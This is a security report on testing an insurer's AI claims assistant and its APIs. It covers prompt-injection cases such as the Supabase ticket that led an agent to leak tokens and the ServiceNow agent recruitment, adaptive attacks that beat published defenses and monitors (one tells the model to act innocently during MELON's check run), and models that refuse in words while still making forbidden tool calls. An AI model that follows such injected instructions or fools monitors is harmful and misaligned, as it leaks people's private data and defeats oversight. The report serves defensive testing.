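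Following the rule does not guarantee least privilege. The separate token has to come from the data API's own authorization server, but the rule doesn't specify whose access the token carries. A server could comply by calling the data API with a shared service credential, although the same document also requires servers to keep data from unauthorized parties. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), makes authorization optional and directs servers that run as a local program to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. A tester who finds an MCP server in front of private records should therefore find out which credential it uses to call the data API.

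### A second check in the database

The weakness of the data API's check is that a programmer can add an endpoint, an address for one kind of request, and forget to compare the member number with the token. Row-level security covers that mistake because the database itself restricts which rows each query may return.

For the insurer, the rule on the claims table would allow a row only if its member number matches that of the member the data API is serving. The data API takes that number from the token and sets it at the start of each request. A query for every claim in the table then returns only that member's claims. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a table with row security turned on but no rule returns no rows, so a forgotten rule leads to complaints from users instead of a leak.

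Testers should look for accounts that are exempt from a table's rules. The table's owner is normally exempt, as are superusers and any account with a special bypass permission, according to a guide on Tessl, a platform for developers who work with coding agents. If the data API connects with the account that created the tables, which is easy to do by accident, the rules never apply. The guide also notes that a rule hides forbidden rows without raising an error. An empty answer may therefore mean either that the database blocked the request or that the member has no claims. Testers tell the two apart by planting canary records, fake records that each contain a unique value, because they already know those records exist.

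### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, demonstrated an attack on an agent that held one of the exempt accounts. The database came from Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL for app developers. Willison (2025) quotes the description of the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

*When AI Has Root*, by Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, describes a customer support system with three kinds of access. Customers used a public form, and row-level security limited them to their own tickets. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. A developer had a coding assistant, Cursor, connected to the database through an MCP server, using an account that bypassed row-level security by design.

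The attacker filed a ticket that instructed the assistant to read a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and copy the contents into the ticket as a new message. When the developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets, it could follow the instructions and post the keys where the attacker could see them. The result was much like that of TrendAI's simulated help desk, though the weak point there was a read-only limit that didn't hold.

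A support worker who fell for the same ticket could not have done this damage, because the worker's account had no access to the keys. The rules restricting customers also worked throughout. The owner had restricted everyone likely to read a stranger's ticket except the agent, which was the most likely to follow instructions in it.

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase confirmed the demonstration but disputed how people described it. The company said that nobody had reported a real customer leak of this kind. It also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security, although a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. Both points are fair, and the second supports the argument for limiting permissions, because the failure came from the choice of account.

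Supabase had already tried defenses aimed at the model. It wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands, checked that weaker models resisted the attack, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. A developer can work on a copy instead, but the insurer's assistant needs members' actual bills to explain them. Willison points out that a read-only connection would have closed the route through which the keys leaked, but he still considers the risk of a read-only connection to a whole database enormous. The insurer's agent is already read-only, so the remaining thing to change is the account it uses to connect.

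### Comparing reach with need

A tester can check least privilege without sending the model any messages. The owner gives the tester the credential the harness uses. The tester then calls the data API directly with it, lists everything that comes back, and compares the list with what the agent's tasks require.

The tester lists what the agent needs before reviewing its current access, because people tend to find a use for any access they already have. To make the list, the tester might take 500 past questions, with names removed, and mark which endpoints and fields the correct answers used. The credential serves one conversation at a time, so it needs to reach only the records of one member, or of a few in a family. An owner may object that the assistant serves every member and so needs every member's records, but that is true only over a year of conversations.

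Suppose the insurer's data API also serves its call center and billing department, and has 14 endpoints. The three tools use 3 of them. The endpoint behind get_member returns 40 fields per member, including a bank account number, and the 500 answers used 6. The comparison then looks like this:

| | Needed | Shared service credential | User-scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints that respond | 3 | 14 | 3 |
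| Fields get_member returns | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| Members within reach | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1 |
| Member details within reach (fields × members) | 6 | 80,000,000 | 40 |

The user-scoped credential removes nearly all of the excess but leaves 34 fields that no answer used. The programmers can remove those by having the data API return only the 6 fields when the token's actor is the claims assistant. The agent can still reach the member's own bills, and someone else could plant a note that targets them.

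The tester can measure the third row on a test copy of the system with 200 fake members, since they cannot read two million people's records to do it. In this example, 10 of the fake members have each authorized one other fake member to see their records. The tester obtains a token for each fake member and uses it to request all 200 members' records from the 3 endpoints, which makes 120,000 requests. Exactly 630 should succeed, because at each endpoint 200 requests are for the member's own records and 10 are for records the member has permission to see. The other 119,370 should return nothing. At 50 requests a second, the run takes 40 minutes.

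Two test accounts would be enough to show that an endpoint lacks the check altogether. Using more helps catch mistakes that affect only some members, so the 200 accounts should include unusual cases, such as people who have left the insurer, children on a parent's plan, and members who joined through a merger and have numbers in an older format.

Some requests should fail for reasons unrelated to the member number. The tester sends an expired token, one altered after the server signed it, one issued for the agent API instead of the data API, and one without permission to read notes. A request to change a canary record shows whether the data API enforces the read-only limit or relies on the tools to enforce it.

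The harness may also hold more than one credential. Programmers sometimes keep an old shared credential as a fallback for when token exchange is slow, or leave one in the settings after a trial. OWASP describes a similar problem with plugins that stay available to an agent after developers have tried them and chosen a different one. The tester should run the same comparison with every credential the harness can read, and check the data API's logs to see which ones ordinary conversations use.

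### Enforcing rules around the agent's tool calls

Token checks apply to each request separately. Some researchers also want to enforce rules on sequences of tool calls, so that what an agent has already read limits what it may do next. Ji and colleagues built such a system, SEAgent, and tested its protection and overhead.

SEAgent gives each tool fixed labels for whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results may contain text from strangers, and whether those results are personal. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools' output has reached the agent before each new call. It then checks the graph against a list of rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside text has already come in. Another blocks the email tool after the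 agent has read highly sensitive personal data. Neither rule depends on wording, so rewording an attack doesn't help against them.

AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.14% of its scenarios against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. Every attack in a second test set, InjecAgent, also failed against SEAgent. These results are more meaningful than a zero success rate from a trained model, because they follow from SEAgent's rules and not from the model's behavior. They still cover only the actions the rules describe.

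To measure the cost, Ji and colleagues ran both agents on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks with no attacker, and counted the share of tool calls that were correct:

| Tools the task needs | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |
| All tasks | 72.97% | 68.29% |

The overall difference is modest, as they say, but the loss on two-tool tasks, such as member 1041's question about her last visit, is substantial. That loss probably comes from SEAgent's memory component, which uses a language model to choose what the agent remembers between turns, rather than from the rules. In a second version of the test, which put each task into a single request and switched off the memory component, the gap on two-tool tasks shrank to about 8 points, and the rules wrongly blocked none of those tasks. The memory component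 also added time, with one-tool tasks taking 5.79 seconds on average, against 1.83 for the unprotected agent.

Other designs interfere more with ordinary tasks. IsolateGPT walls tools off from each other and has a language model plan the work between them. On the single-request version, it got 37.32% of two-tool calls right, against 79.27% for the unprotected agent, and wrongly flagged 18.31% of those harmless tasks as attacks.

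SEAgent's published rules would do little for the insurer. They block writing, executing and emailing, and the claims assistant only reads. If a clinic's note led the agent to list member 1042's claims, SEAgent would allow the call because it allows any call that no rule covers. Ji and colleagues also didn't test attacks by a dishonest user. They rely on keeping each user's history separate, which doesn't stop a user from asking for someone else's record. Rules can test a tool's arguments, so the insurer could block any call whose member number differs from the signed-in member's, but the data API should already make that check. Rules like SEAgent's would be more useful if the insurer later gave the assistant a tool that sends email or changes a member's address, since a valid token for member 1041 would permit both.

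## The case for testing the API behind the chat window

Rules on the agent's tool calls, like SEAgent's, have no effect on an attacker who sends requests directly to the data API. For this reason, some people would put the main defense in the ordinary software around the model. They argue that the largest known exposures around AI assistants came from mistakes that web developers were making long before language models existed and that no conversation with the assistant would have revealed. They would have a tester examine the insurer's two APIs before the chat page.

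### McHire

McHire is a site where people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. Its chatbot, Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site after reading complaints that the bot gave nonsensical answers. They published their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on Carroll's site, ian.sh.

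The researchers first tried prompt injection in the chat. Every attempt failed, apparently because Olivia could only choose from a fixed list of replies. If they had tested only the chat, they would have had nothing to report.

They then found the sign-in page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox staff. They signed in with 123456 as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. All its employees worked for Paradox, so the account exposed no applicants. To see how the system worked, the researchers applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their own application from the restaurant's side. The page fetched the application from an internal API using a number called lead_id, which was about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the API returned a real applicant's name, email address, phone number and address. It also returned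 a token that would have let them sign in as that applicant and read the raw chat.

The password gave Carroll and Curry access to one fake restaurant. The API then gave them records from all the others because it never checked which restaurant the requested applicant belonged to. They point out that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have done the same.

The researchers put the exposure at more than 64 million applicants. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox replied that most of the records were chats not tied to any candidate and contained no personal information. It added that the researchers had downloaded seven records, five of which included contact details. Neither side has published a count of real people, so 64 million is best read as the approximate number of accessible records. Paradox accepts that the API had the flaw, that nobody had used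 the test account since 2019, and that its own penetration tests had missed the problem.

Someone who signs in to an API may not be authorized to use it, because passwords can be stolen. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's device, although Paradox said that few of them still worked.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli for its staff of more than 43,000. On February 28, 2026, an autonomous agent run by CodeWall, a security startup, attacked it from the internet without a login. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints. Twenty-two of them required no authentication, and one of those saved users' searches to a database.

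That endpoint received its data as JSON, which gives every value a field name, such as "status" for the value "paid". Lilli's programmers had sent the values to the database separately from the command, which is the standard fix for SQL injection, but had pasted the field names into the command itself. The standard fix doesn't cover names, because table and column names have to be part of the command. An attacker who writes the whole request chooses the field names too. CodeWall's agent saw its own field names repeated in the database's error messages, used those messages to work out the structure of the command, and received live data after fifteen attempts.

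Nobody could have found this flaw through Lilli's chat window, because the page's code sets the field names and users can enter only values.

CodeWall reports that within two hours its agent could read and write the entire production database, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also read individual employees' search histories by exploiting a missing check like the one at McHire. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

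McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention data about McKinsey's own employees.

A critical commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), explains how both accounts could be true. It distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data the attacker opened, and data the attacker took. CodeWall's figures refer to the first category and McKinsey's statement to the second. CodeWall published no screenshots or working requests, so outsiders can't tell whether its agent retrieved 46.5 million messages or read that number from the database's row counts. The commentary still describes the vulnerability as credible, partly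 because McKinsey acknowledged and patched it.

Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, takes much the same view in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. He says the public record doesn't prove every number but supports the general sequence: exposed endpoints, missing authentication, unsafe construction of database commands, and missing checks on individual records. On this reading, attackers got in through ordinary flaws, and the AI only increased the damage they could do. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker with write access could have changed the assistant's behavior without trying to manipulate it through chat.

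The insurer has a similar weak point even though its agent's tools are read-only. If the harness loads the system prompt from a database table that an unrelated endpoint can write to, an attacker could remove the rule that limits the assistant to the signed-in member's claims, and the change would affect all two million members at once. D'Angelo therefore recommends that audits cover where a company keeps its prompts and who can edit them.

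### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal requests. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, of the security company AppOmni, reported that a stranger could run a customer's AI agents as any of its users, needing only that user's email address. AppOmni calls the flaw BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot has an API that lets other programs, such as a company's Slack bot, pass on messages from their users. The API has to establish which program is calling and which person wrote the message. For the connections it added for AI agents, ServiceNow identified the program by one fixed secret that it had shipped to every customer. It identified the person by an email address in the request, with no password or second factor. Anyone who learned the secret could therefore send messages as any user by supplying that user's email address.

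This did limited harm by itself, because the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. But the same API could start AI agents. One of them, an example that ServiceNow shipped with the product, could create records in any table. Costello used it to create an administrator account, then reset the account's password and signed in.

The tool asked for confirmation before creating each record. Costello never saw the question, but he waited about ten seconds and sent an approval, and the agent went ahead. The attacker himself approved the action, which could also happen in the insurer's claims chat.

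ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after Costello's report by changing the secrets and removing the example agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

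A tester who signs in to the chat page has proved who they are, so they never learn how the API handles requests from someone who hasn't. The insurer's tester should therefore list every program that may call the agent API, such as the mobile app, the call center's software and perhaps an employer's benefits site, and find out how each one proves which member it is acting for. If any of them can get a token for member 1041 by supplying her email address, the token checks in the data API will approve the attacker's requests.

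CodeWall and AppOmni sell security products, so they have an interest in making such flaws sound dramatic. Three large cases also don't show how common the flaws are. But the cases are consistent with OWASP's finding that prompt injection would not have made its top ten on recorded incidents alone.

### Broken object-level authorization

McHire and Lilli both had a flaw called broken object-level authorization. Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's testing guide, defines it as an API's failure to properly enforce authorization for each object a client accesses. An object here is a single record, such as a member, a claim or a note. Older texts call it an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

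*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from CISA and other American and Australian security agencies, explains why the flaw is so common. Every application has its own rules about who may see what, so programmers can't install a standard library that fixes the problem. The insurer's rules would have to cover a husband with permission to see his wife's claims, a parent whose child has just turned eighteen, and a divorced couple who once shared a policy. A missed check can have very large consequences even without AI. The advisory cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files from one American company.

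Automatic scanners often miss the flaw because both the request and the record the API returns are well formed. To detect it, a scanner would need information showing that the record belongs to somebody else. CISA warns that not all scanners can detect these flaws and that those that can may need special configuration.

Many developers use long random identifiers instead of consecutive numbers, so that an attacker can't reach the next record by subtracting one. This would have slowed the attack on McHire. But identifiers also appear in links, emails and support tickets, and the agencies warn against using random identifiers as a security control, so the insurer still needs the authorization check.

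### The two-account test

OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* recommends testing for this flaw with at least two accounts that have different records, so that the tester knows real identifiers belonging to someone else and doesn't have to guess them.

The tester creates two fake members, A and B, on a test copy of the insurer's system, along with canary records for B: a claim with a unique amount and a clinic's note with an invented phrase. The tester then signs in as A, obtains A's token for the data API, and uses it to request B's records. The run with 200 fake members, described earlier, checks many accounts but varies only the member number. The two-account test tries every other way of identifying or selecting a record:

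| What the tester changes | Request made with A's token | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Member number | B's details, claims and notes | Refusal |
| Record number | A claim or note that belongs to B | Refusal |
| Filter | Claims on a date when only B visited a clinic | An empty list |
| Search text | The invented phrase from B's note | An empty list |
| Missing value | Claims with the member number left blank | An error, or A's claims only |
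| Two values | A's number in the address and B's in the body | An error, or A's claims only |
| Page marker | Page two of a list that B had opened | Refusal |

Testing the record number often reveals the flaw because programmers tend to protect the member number and forget that a claim has its own number. The request with two values catches a subtler mistake, in which the code that checks permission reads one number and the code that fetches the record reads the other. CISA advises that both parts should interpret a request the same way.

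Each request also needs a control, in which the tester repeats it with B's token and should get B's records. Without the control, a refusal might mean only that the tester misspelled a field name. The tester also swaps the roles, so that B requests A's records, and repeats every request without a token, which would have revealed Lilli's 22 open endpoints.

Y-Security says a secure API normally responds to an unauthorized request with status code 401 (not signed in) or 403 (not allowed), and that a code of 200 with another user's record proves the flaw. A code of 200 with an empty list is the correct response to a filter or a search. Some APIs return 404 ("not found") to avoid confirming that a record exists. The tester should compare the response for B's real claim with the response for a claim number that nobody has. If they differ, an attacker can find out which claims exist. That matters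 little for claim numbers, but it matters a lot if the API also accepts email addresses, because the attacker can then find out who is a member.

The tester should include all 14 of the data API's endpoints, because an attacker who reaches the API isn't limited to the 3 that the agent's tools use. Testing seven changes at each endpoint, in both directions, takes 196 requests and 196 controls, which a script can send in under a minute. Each request has one correct answer, so the results don't have to be estimated from many attempts, as a model's resistance does. The programmers can run the script again whenever they change the API.

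The tester also needs clear permission. Price told The Stack that CodeWall considered McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities to be authorization for the attack on Lilli. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* disagrees, because nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live database. The insurer's written permission should therefore name both the chat page and the data API, and any other company that runs either one should also agree.

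### How a refusal in chat hides an open API

Suppose a tester skips the data API, signs in to the chat page as A and asks for B's claims. The assistant replies that it can discuss only A's own claims. This doesn't show that the data API is secure. The model may have declined without making any tool call, in which case the data API was never tested. Or it may have requested B's claims, received them, and then declined to repeat them. Either way, the data API could be giving any member's records to any caller while the model's refusal hides the problem, which is called masking.

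Masking also makes chat testing slow. Suppose the data API has no check at all, and the model shows a stranger's claims in one attempt out of 500. A tester who makes 100 attempts through the chat has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of seeing nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of seeing the leak, the tester would need about 1,500 attempts. A direct request to the data API would reveal it the first time.

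Models sometimes refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in simulated workplaces, where each model had tools that could reach sensitive records. They scored the tool calls separately from the final reply. In one pharmaceutical example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while using forbidden settings to call the tools that query clinical data and export documents. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify that a request was authorized before calling any tool, they refused in words while making the forbidden call in 219 cases. Blocking the forbidden calls in software reduced leaks of personal information from all six models, although the models attempted those calls just as often.

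In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests, first with no tools and then with tools connected. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in plain chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were connected. Some of that gap may come from the wording, because the prompts for the second setting named specific tools. The models are also small or old by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to a model that the insurer would rent today. Still, the result is a reason not to test the rented model in the supplier's own chat window, where it has no connection to the claims tools.

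*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open models could make the call that fetches data and then refuse the request in writing, and it concludes that a written refusal can't prove the model withheld the call.

Even if the model doesn't show B's claims to A, they are now in the conversation. A later question might draw them out, or a flaw in how the agent API handles conversation history might expose them. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested systems of several cooperating agents for this kind of leak. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final answer passed every privacy check while sensitive data leaked into the agents' messages to each other or into their stored memory. The insurer has a single agent, so the percentage doesn't apply, but an audit of its final answers alone would also miss leaks outside those answers.

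To see past the mask, the tester needs the harness's log of tool calls alongside the chat. The same reply can then lead to different conclusions:

| What A sees in the chat | Tool call in the log | Data API's response | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | None | None | The model declined, and the API is untested |
| A refusal | For B's claims | Refusal | The API's check worked for this request |
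| A refusal | For B's claims | B's claims | The API is open, and the model hid it |
| Claims described as B's | None | None | The model made them up |

Canary records prevent the false alarm in the last row. If the amounts in the answer don't match the ones the tester planted, the model invented them.

A well-designed harness makes masking worse. If it fills in the member number from the token, as the previous section recommended, the model can't ask for B's claims by number, whatever A types. Chat tests of that request will then always pass, even if the data API behind the harness checks nothing. That flaw would matter once another program started calling the same API, so a better harness makes it more important to test the data API directly.

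### What a correct API still allows

But a data API can enforce its rules perfectly and still give a fooled agent everything the agent is entitled to read. Suppose the harness uses a shared service credential. The tester could run the two-account test with the tokens of A and B, see the API refuse every request for the other member's records, and report that the API is sound. Meanwhile, the harness would be calling the same API with a key that passes every check. The test needs to use the credential the harness actually sends. If that is a shared key, the test can't be run, because the API has no way to tell A's conversation from B's.

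With a credential limited to user A's records, the data API protects B's claims. But if instructions injected into a clinic's note made the agent leak A's diagnosis through an image URL, the API would still give the agent that diagnosis, and this would be correct because the request was made for A.

AppOmni found a similar problem at ServiceNow. CyberScoop reports that a user with few privileges could write instructions into a data field that an agent working for a more privileged user would later read. That agent could then recruit more powerful agents to open restricted records or change data. The attacks worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the behavior was an intentional design choice and updated its documentation. Fixing BodySnatcher would not have prevented these attacks, because the agents used access they legitimately had.

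The McHire and Lilli cases also don't show that prompt injection is hard. Carroll and Curry's attempt failed against Olivia, a bot that seemed able to give only prepared answers. CodeWall's account describes an attack on the software around Lilli, with no attempt to fool the model in conversation. The insurer's assistant writes its own answers and reads notes from thousands of clinics, so Olivia's resistance is almost no evidence of how it would respond.

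## Does the model's resistance hold against a persistent attacker?

Fable 5.1's 0.0% for tool use on Gray Swan's benchmark came from attacks that people had aimed at other models. In an adaptive attack, someone targeting the claims assistant could read its replies and change the wording until something worked.

A model can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to attack in other ways. Its developer may have trained it on the same or similar examples, so it may recognize those without having learned to treat every clinic's note as information rather than instructions. This would still help in most uses of machine learning, because new cases tend to resemble old ones, but an attacker looks for cases that don't.

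### Twelve defenses from 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful content. The researchers tested the other ten against injected instructions.

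In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed wordings, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and wrote new versions of the best ones. In the search attack, one language model did the rewriting, and another rated each attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it. The ratings showed which failures came closest to succeeding, which a plain yes or no would not, and without that information the search would be little better than guessing. The reinforcement learning attack trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it for wordings that scored well. A gradient attack, which uses the target's internal calculations to choose words, proved unreliable, and the researchers tried it on only one defense. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

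The automated attacks reached these rates:

| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
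| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 95% |

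The defenses were tested differently, so the rows are not a ranking. Earlier attack success rates on AgentDojo's standard attacks are available for three of them. These rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so the search found wordings that presented the attacker's task as a step the request required. A clinic's note could do the same by describing a check of another member's claims as part of the insurer's billing procedure. Attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the text could then tell the model to behave innocently in MELON's second run.

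People did better than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Most of their individual attempts still failed. Fewer than 3% of submissions got past MELON on any of the six models the researchers list, but 69 injections succeeded.

These results come from 2025 systems, and the attackers had advantages that a clinic would lack. For example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defense, not how much effort it would take. The rates therefore don't predict how often someone would break the insurer's assistant. They do show that a defense can stop nearly all known attacks and still fail almost completely against new ones.

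American government testers had found a similar gap nine months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, describes tests of an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to injection. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

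### A trained attacker against current models

Newer models are much harder to attack, but adaptive attacks still do far better than known ones. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 programming scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

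Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios out of 40 in which at least one attempt succeeded. All three models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 2.05%, 18 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 0.39%, 11 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
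| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 0.09%, 5 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

In the clearest case, Opus 5, better training for the attacker raised attackers' success rate in the same scenarios from under 3% of attempts to over 90%. Some of the successes came when an older model answered in its place, but others were against Opus 5 itself. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which fitted the tests of the time. The Decoder reported that month that attacks had failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios.

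The fixed benchmark also ranked the models differently. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in July, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Against the stronger trained attacker, Sonnet 5 was by far the more resistant. The July benchmark covered more than programming, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, an insurer that compared the models on the July figures alone could have picked the one that is easier to break.

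Fable 5.1's results are harder to interpret because, as in the browser test, Anthropic's hacking filter often sent requests to Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the planted instructions. That is a strong result, although the filter may have removed the attacks most likely to work.

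The insurer would want to know whether an attacker can choose which model answers. The filters react to text in the conversation, and a clinic writes some of that text. If a few lines about malware in a note could switch the conversation to an older model, an attacker could add them on purpose. Switches occurred in under 10% of runs in the tool-use part of the fixed benchmark, but nobody had designed those attacks to cause one.

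It is still unclear whether the successor models can resist a persistent attacker. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for hacking-related requests, according to a review of its card on the blog thezvi. Opus 5.5 at least matches Opus 5 on Anthropic's injection tests, but a model that only matched Opus 5 could still fail all 40 programming scenarios. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some settings, so the improvement on injection tests doesn't cover every kind of instruction.

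Resistance also varies widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a programming test. When it operated a graphical interface, the attacker's success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Fable 5.1 had the opposite pattern in September. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts in graphical interfaces and did far better in programming. Neither setting is much like one with three read-only lookup tools, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has no adaptive test of that setup.

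### What repeated attempts add up to

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which treats attempts as independent, overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed against Opus 5, as it did for Opus 4.5. On the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance p of success in one attempt was 0.4%. For k = 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.996^15, or 5.8%, but the reported figure was 4.8%. Rounding doesn't account for the difference, since even a p of 0.35% would give 5.1%. In the July figures, the success rate for one attempt was 0.2%, so the formula gives 3.0% for fifteen attempts, but Gray Swan measured 2.0%.

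Differences in difficulty between scenarios, the likely explanation for Opus 4.5, can account for this gap too. Suppose that 14.8% of attempts succeeded in one of the benchmark's 37 scenarios and no attempts succeeded in the other 36. The average success rate per attempt would still be 0.4%. Within fifteen attempts, an attacker would succeed about 91% of the time in the weak scenario, which averages 2.5% across all 37. If every scenario instead had the same 0.4% success rate per attempt, the average within fifteen attempts would be 5.8%. The reported 4.8% lies between these two averages, so the weakness was uneven but not confined to a single scenario.

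The 0.4% is an average across scenarios, but the insurer runs one agent with a few kinds of task. That agent could be among the 36 or be the weak one.

Shade's results were also uneven across scenarios. With probes on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If that rate had been the same in every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced a success in about 39 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in 18. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which it succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. In those 36 scenarios, the attacker mostly just needed more attempts.

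CAISI measured the effect of repetition alone. It ran attacks 25 times each against five harmful tasks, such as emailing out a login code or stealing the largest files in a user's cloud storage. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the harm also differs. Stealing the files succeeded less often than sending a harmless email, but it would be far more serious.

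The formula can be wrong in the other direction when the attacker learns, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few wordings that partly worked and quickly improved them. Measuring p from the first attempts and applying the formula would have made the defense look safe.

### How many tries a real attacker gets

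Anthropic calls the setup of its adaptive tests a "deliberately permissive threat model". The attacker practices on the same scenarios that are scored and has 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each further attempt raises the risk that somebody notices. This is a good argument that the tests overstate the risk for an assistant that only a company's own staff can use. The argument is weaker for the claims assistant, which is open to 2,000,000 members.

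Anyone with a policy can practice an attack on their own records. A clinic employee who is also a member could add a note to one of her own claims, ask the assistant about that visit, and revise the note until the attack works. She may not need to practice on the insurer's agent. The attacks that CAISI's testers wrote for office tasks also worked on travel, messaging and banking tasks, and the testers concluded that attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of their target.

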